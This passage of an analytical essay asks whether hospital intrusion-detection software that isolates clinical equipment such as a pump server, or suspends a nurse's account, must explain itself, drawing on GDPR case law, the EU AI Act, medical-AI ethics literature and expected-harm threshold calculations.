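Isolating the pump server is a decision about a machine, so these articles probably do not apply to it. The nurse's suspension comes closer to qualifying, because the software evaluated a person's behaviour and acted without human involvement. It is less clear whether the effect was significant enough. The GDPR gives automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a significant effect. A suspension that a supervisor lifts after ten minutes seems less serious, but one that leads to disciplinary action might qualify.

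Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply if a person makes the decision, but token approval might not count as making it. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score.

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her it had given certain personal data equal weight. But the information it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

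The Court ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

A hospital could not meet this standard by giving the nurse a file of neural-network weights. An unfaithful explanation should also fail, even if it is easy to read, because it does not describe what the software did. The Court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the nurse, that might be a counterfactual explanation such as "If the patient had been on your own ward, the score would have been 0.40, and the software would not have suspended your account."

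The hospital can calculate that score without understanding the model's inner workings, but it needs the original input and the same version of the model. If it has discarded either, it may be unable to give the nurse a correct explanation.

A vendor might object that the model is a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that in such a dispute, the company must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

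The judgment concerned a credit score and does not deal with security software. It gives the affected person a right to an explanation, but does not require the detector to be readable or to explain each alarm to an analyst.

### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act places its main duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must log events automatically, come with information that helps users interpret their output, and allow human oversight. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems. Most hospital intrusion detectors probably fall outside this category, but one might qualify in any of three ways.

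The first is as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The Act explains this category in *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu. The recital covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not mention hospitals. Under the recital, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components.

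The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on draft guidelines, includes a European Commission example of software that is not high-risk. The software monitors an energy company's network for attacks, alerts security staff, and works independently of the systems that control the grid. A detector that disconnects a pump server by itself does more than that, so the example gives less support for treating it as not high-risk.

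A detector can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. It now covers a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers them. A detector inside an infusion pump might meet the second condition if its mistakes could stop the pump. A separate detector that monitors the whole hospital network is much less likely to qualify because it is not part of the pump.

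The third way concerns staff. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that software would count as high-risk if it systematically evaluates workers' behaviour, even without affecting their pay or hours. A detector that scores each nurse's use of patient records could qualify. The draft exempts monitoring that other laws require, but a hospital would have to show that such a law requires this scoring.

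The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists separately, including critical infrastructure and worker monitoring, and from 2 August 2028 to components of regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council also allow the Commission to limit some of the duties for medical devices where device law already gives equal protection.

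Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could include detectors in some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other hospitals, a detector's exemption may depend on whether the vendor's routine retraining counts as a significant design change.

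## Must a system that isolates clinical equipment explain itself?

Even where the law does not require a detector to give reasons, a hospital might decide that it should. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. An action that may harm patients needs a justification when someone takes it.
2. A detector's score and track record are not enough to justify the action.
3. An explanation of the score supplies what is missing.
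4. Available methods can produce such explanations.

If all four claims are true, an unexplained alarm should never disconnect the pump server. Most of the debate concerns medical AI that recommends diagnoses or treatments, so its arguments may not apply to an alarm about a machine.

### Acting only with a justification

A good reason found the next morning does not help a patient who got the wrong dose because the server was offline. Requiring a reason before the system isolates equipment also creates a chance to notice that the pumps are in use. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives operators of industrial equipment advice from nine government agencies. It holds humans responsible for physical safety and urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice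 them.

People can justify a rule in advance and then let a machine apply it without explaining each decision. Engineers work out when a circuit breaker should cut the power before they install it. Similarly, a hospital could justify the rule "disconnect any office computer that starts encrypting shared files" months before an attack. The rule "disconnect anything that scores 0.95" is harder to justify, because it applies the same threshold to a pump server and an office printer.

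Leaving the server connected can also harm patients if an intruder is using it to reach the pumps. Any demand to justify isolating the server therefore applies equally to leaving it connected.

### Whether a track record is enough

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) contrasts two views of when a doctor may use an opaque system's output. On the "Validation View", the system need only have met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices. On the "Explanation View", the doctor must also receive an explanation of why the system produced the output.

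Holm defends the Explanation View with an example from Bjerring and Busch. In it, an opaque system recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed. The doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not why it ranks this treatment above the alternatives, so they can't properly discuss whether the treatment suits her.

Holm limits this argument to decisions that doctors and patients make together, and accepts that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough. Patients do not help decide whether to disconnect a pump server, so the example gives little support for requiring an explanation there. Holm also argues that a statistical output cannot settle what to do, because the decision also depends on values. This applies to the pump server, because the score of 0.95 does not reflect how badly the ward needs it, and an explanation of the score would not either.

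A better reason to distrust a track record is that it describes past conditions. The model that scored almost perfectly on CICIDS2017 detected none of the denial-of-service flows on a university campus. Intruders also change their methods to avoid detection.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explainability in medicine. As *“Just” accuracy?* summarises his view, doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works because medical knowledge is so incomplete, and opaque decisions are already common. He considers empirical support for these decisions most important.

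Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium stabilises mood for reasons that are still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. A hospital could likewise harm patients by choosing the less accurate of two detectors because its decisions are easier to explain.

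Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals can both test a system and explain it. They point out that clinical trials may use unrepresentative patients and quickly go out of date. They also reject the comparison with drugs, because medicine already requires users to understand some tools. For instance, only specialists operate X-ray machines, since somebody has to control the ways they can fail.

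London's standard is also harder for an intrusion detector to meet than it may seem, because a benchmark only counts correct labels and doesn't measure what happens to patients, as a drug trial does. If a hospital has recently tested its detector on the same type of equipment and counted the mistakes, that record could justify isolating a device without an explanation. But an explanation of one alarm can't make up for tests that nobody has done.

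### What an explanation could add

An explanation lets a person compare the detector's reasons with facts the detector lacks. For example, if the explanation cites a device's connection to a new destination, an analyst can ask the manufacturer about it. Cinà and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense, because glucose level has a clear meaning.

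Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) rejected this use of explanations. According to Cinà and colleagues, they accepted that explanation methods can help people study a system's general behaviour, but not that these methods help with a single case, where users often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible and have to rely on intuition. Holm describes the "interpretability gap" behind this objection. A heat map may show that one area of a lung image influenced the output, but not what the system found there. The doctor is likely to assume that the system found what the doctor would have looked for.

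Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommended validation instead of explanation. Holm quotes their call for "thorough and rigorous validation" across as many populations as possible, to show that patients' outcomes improve and that the system doesn't disproportionately harm marginalised groups. For a detector, that would mean testing it at several hospitals and on each type of equipment, and counting the patients whose care an isolation disrupted.

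Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Flow records fall between images and medical records, because an analyst can check a new destination but not Kitsune's "radius" feature.

Even a clear and faithful explanation may not justify an action. "The score was high because it was two in the morning" could describe the detector accurately and still be a poor reason to disconnect a server. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that an explanation may not justify an output, but argues that it can help a doctor justify a decision. The paper suggests combining explanations with information about who designed the system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. Much of that information comes from validation, so the proposal supports using explanations alongside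 a track record.

### Whether current methods can supply it

Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation cannot fully match the model, and this objection also applies here. Holm answers that simplified scientific models, such as the ideal gas law, still help people understand real gases. Hatherley and colleagues add that doctors rely on human experts whose stated reasons often differ from their actual reasoning.

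They also cite studies that measured benefits. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions with an AI system and heat maps than with the AI system alone. The radiologists with heat maps were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Wang and Yin found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

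Hatherley and colleagues also report studies that found the opposite or raised doubts about such benefits. Explanations sometimes made teams of people and AI perform worse, and explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. In one study, explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* argues that an explanation can lead doctors to trust a model because it confirms what they already believe, or to reject a good model because it conflicts with what they know. An analyst could make either mistake with the pump server.

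Reviews of medical AI have found little direct evidence on this question. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found no study using SHAP, LIME or a similar method that had fully validated its explanations with clinicians. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that few prospective studies have tested whether explanations improve diagnosis or treatment. The user studies with security analysts were small and did not involve clinical equipment. CISA and its partner agencies encourage operators to explore explanation tools where possible, but call it an "open question" whether these techniques are adequate for industrial control.

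A heat map's usefulness to a radiologist is weak evidence that SHAP values will help someone decide whether to isolate a pump server. The premise that current methods can supply the needed explanation is therefore unproven for isolation, though better tests might still support it.

### How certain a hospital needs to be

The argument so far leaves out how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real. C_false is the harm of isolating a system when there is no attack, and C_miss is the extra harm of leaving it connected during a real one. The expected harm is:

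- (1 − p) × C_false if the hospital isolates the system
- p × C_miss if the hospital leaves it connected

Isolation is the better choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a missed attack causes 20 units of harm, wrongly isolating an idle workstation causes 1, and wrongly isolating the pump server while it is in use causes 10. The table compares the two machines for an alarm with a 9 percent chance of being real, the average in the first section's example.

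| | Idle workstation | Pump server in use |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for isolation | 1/21, or 4.8% | 10/30, or 33% |
| Expected harm of isolating at 9% | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| Expected harm of leaving it connected at 9% | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The same alarm justifies isolating the workstation but not the pump server. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to know what each machine does, but they don't need an explanation of the score.

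The result depends heavily on the costs, which are judgements. If a missed attack on the pump server is assigned a cost of 200 instead of 20, the server's threshold falls to 4.8 percent, and the alarm justifies isolating it too. Clinicians and managers who disagree about isolation may be disagreeing about these costs, in which case a better explanation of the score would not help.

C_miss also has to allow for the disruption that isolation causes during a real attack. If an attack would do 30 units of damage and isolation prevents all of it but causes 10 units of disruption to care, C_miss is 20. If the intruder has already moved to other machines, isolation prevents less damage, so C_miss falls and the threshold rises.

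The formula also treats each alarm separately. With about 1,000 false alarms a day, staff could not reconnect every workstation quickly, so each further false alarm would do more harm than the last.

### When an explanation changes the decision

An explanation changes the decision whether to isolate a system only if it moves the probability of an attack across the threshold. At 9 percent, the odds of an attack are about 1 to 10, while isolating the pump server requires odds of 1 to 2. To justify isolating it, the analyst therefore needs evidence that is about five times as likely during an attack as during a false alarm.

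Suppose the explanation ranks the new destination first, as it does in 60 percent of real alarms and 40 percent of false ones. That multiplies the odds that the alarm is real by 1.5 and raises the probability from 9 percent to about 13 percent, so the server should stay connected. The analyst then finds that the update lacks the manufacturer's signature. If this happens in 30 percent of real alarms and 1 percent of false ones, the missing signature alone raises the probability from 9 percent to about 75 percent. The missing signature justifies isolating the server, though the explanation may have prompted the analyst to check the update.

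An explanation could sometimes be enough. Suppose 200 alarms about pump servers each have a 30 percent probability of being real, and 60 of them are. The explanation ranks the new destination first in 100 of these alarms, of which 10 are real, and the connection rate first in the other 100, of which 50 are real.

Without the explanations, the hospital would leave all 200 servers connected and miss 60 attacks, for a loss of 60 × 20 = 1,200. With them, it could isolate only the 100 servers whose explanations ranked connection rate first. The loss would then be 50 × 10 for mistaken isolations plus 10 × 20 for missed attacks, or 700 in total.

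However, the hospital can know these shares only if it has investigated earlier alarms and recorded their explanations. The explanation is useful as evidence here because of that record. Engineers could also build the difference into the score, so that it showed 10 percent for one group of alarms and 50 percent for the other. Analysts would then make the same decisions without seeing an explanation.

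All of this requires calibrated scores. The pump server's score of 0.95 is far above the 33 percent threshold, but with the miscalibration described in the first section, the true probability could be about 0.2 percent, too low to justify isolating even the workstation. A faithful explanation would show which inputs produced the score, but not that it was far too high. CISA and its partners advise operators to learn how false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. A hospital would have to make this comparison for each type of equipment.

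### Ransomware that spreads while someone reads

Suppose dozens of office computers begin rewriting files on a shared drive within a minute. The probability of ransomware is 60 percent, and wrongly disconnecting the computers would do 10 units of damage. An analyst needs ten minutes to read an explanation and check the facts, during which real ransomware would do 40 units of damage.

Even if the analyst always reaches the right answer, waiting has an expected cost of 0.6 × 40 = 24. Disconnecting the computers immediately has an expected cost of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Replacing C_miss with the damage done during the wait gives a threshold for acting at once:

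p > 10 / (10 + 40) = 20%

Requiring someone to read an explanation before the system isolates equipment would do more harm than good. Even if a backup program turns out to have triggered the isolation, the hospital can still justify it by a rule that its staff tested and approved in advance.

For the pump server's single quiet connection, by contrast, if a ten-minute delay would do only 1 unit of harm during a real attack, the threshold for acting at once is a 10/11 probability of attack, or about 91 percent. Below that, the analyst should take the ten minutes.

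An explanation may still help after a detector automatically isolates equipment. CISA and its partners list longer recovery and harder troubleshooting among the effects of AI that people cannot understand. Knowing why the detector flagged the office computers could help staff decide which to reconnect first.

### An opaque detector with fewer errors

Suppose a hospital must choose between a well-tested opaque detector and a readable one that makes more mistakes. Its pump servers face ten attacks a year. A missed attack causes 20 units of harm, and a mistaken isolation causes 10.

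| | Opaque detector | Readable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 1 | 2 |
| Mistaken isolations | 6 | 15 |
| Total harm | 80 | 190 |

Analysts might prevent some of the readable detector's mistakes by reading the rule before they act. To bring that detector's total down to 80, they would have to stop 11 of the 15 mistaken isolations without stopping any justified ones. They could also prevent some of the opaque detector's mistakes by checking the maintenance schedule first. On these figures, the hospital should choose the opaque detector.

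That conclusion is only as reliable as the tests. If a vendor's update raised the opaque detector's mistaken isolations from six to 17 a year, its advantage would disappear. An engineer could read a changed rule before installing it, but would have to repeat the tests to find the same problem in an opaque detector. A hospital that cannot retest after every update therefore has a reason to choose rules it can read, even if they cause some extra errors.

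The hospital may not face this choice, since Rudin argues that readable models often perform about as well as opaque ones. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods.

### Limiting what an alarm can do

A hospital can also reduce the harm that a mistaken alarm causes. Suppose a partial isolation cuts the pump server's internet connection but keeps its links to the pumps and the patient records. A mistake then costs 1 instead of 10, and in a real attack the partial isolation prevents 15 of the 20 units of harm. Comparing the three options gives these ranges:

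| Probability of attack | Action with the least expected harm |
|---|---|
| Below about 6% | Leave the server connected |
| About 6% to 64% | Partial isolation |
| Above about 64% | Full isolation |

At a 9 percent chance of attack, partial isolation is now the best choice. To justify full isolation, an explanation of the score would have to raise the odds of an attack about fivefold. With a milder response planned, it is reasonable to act on the alarm without an explanation.

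The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice for industrial equipment. Its *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* describes three ways to isolate a site: cutting every outside connection, cutting only the affected services, or cutting most connections while keeping a few that special hardware protects. In its example of the second method, the operator temporarily revokes remote access only for an outside company that has been hacked. A hospital could do the same with the pump manufacturer's support connection if its network lets staff cut that connection separately.

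**Protected devices.** NCSC advises operators to identify data flows whose loss during a large-scale isolation could create unsafe conditions. It suggests protecting them with controls such as data diodes. A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, so it could keep sending the pumps' readings to the patient record but could not carry new orders back to the pumps. Protecting traffic in both directions would require a software whitelist like the one in xNIDS.

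If blocks expire automatically, as some of xNIDS's do, the hospital has to decide beforehand what happens if no analyst has checked the alarm by then. Reconnecting an office printer may be safe, but reconnecting a server that is spreading ransomware would restart the attack.

CISA and its partners recommend involving people in critical decisions because operators know the context and can catch errors. However, *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) argues that human oversight of medical AI often becomes a cursory approval because of time pressure, institutional constraints and excessive trust in automation. An analyst with ten seconds to click "approve" adds little protection. Approval is more useful if the analyst has the authority to refuse, has time to check, and knows what the isolation would cut off. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making users wait 30 seconds or record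 their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation. A hospital could test its procedure by inserting false alarms into drills and counting how many people approve the isolation.

The pump server's alarm came shortly after a software update. NCSC notes that operators may switch off some monitoring rules during maintenance to reduce false alarms, but must check that the work is legitimate, because intruders could use maintenance to hide their activity. A hospital could instead keep the detector running during an update and suspend only its ability to isolate the server automatically.

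The nurse who used emergency access to patient records could keep her account while the detector alerted an analyst. The NCSC wants every attempt to use an emergency account at an industrial site to trigger the highest-priority alarm. Such an alarm allows a fast investigation without requiring the software to suspend anyone. If the account were stolen, it would stay open to the thief for longer, so the hospital might limit it to the one patient's record during the investigation.

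A mistaken isolation does less harm if staff can work safely without the server. If drills and printed dose limits reduce that harm from 10 to 4, the threshold at which full isolation is better than leaving the server connected falls from 33 to 17 percent. NCSC advises operators to test isolation plans regularly and, where possible, to design critical systems so that they can work independently. The plans it describes also cover contracts, since a supplier that normally gives remote support may have to send someone to the site.

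CISA and its partners recommend planning how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails, and setting performance limits below which operators return to other methods. They also warn that people who depend on AI may lose the skill of running equipment without it. Both documents give advice for industrial sites and contain no measurements from hospitals, so a hospital would have to run its own drills to learn how long its nurses can safely program pumps by hand.
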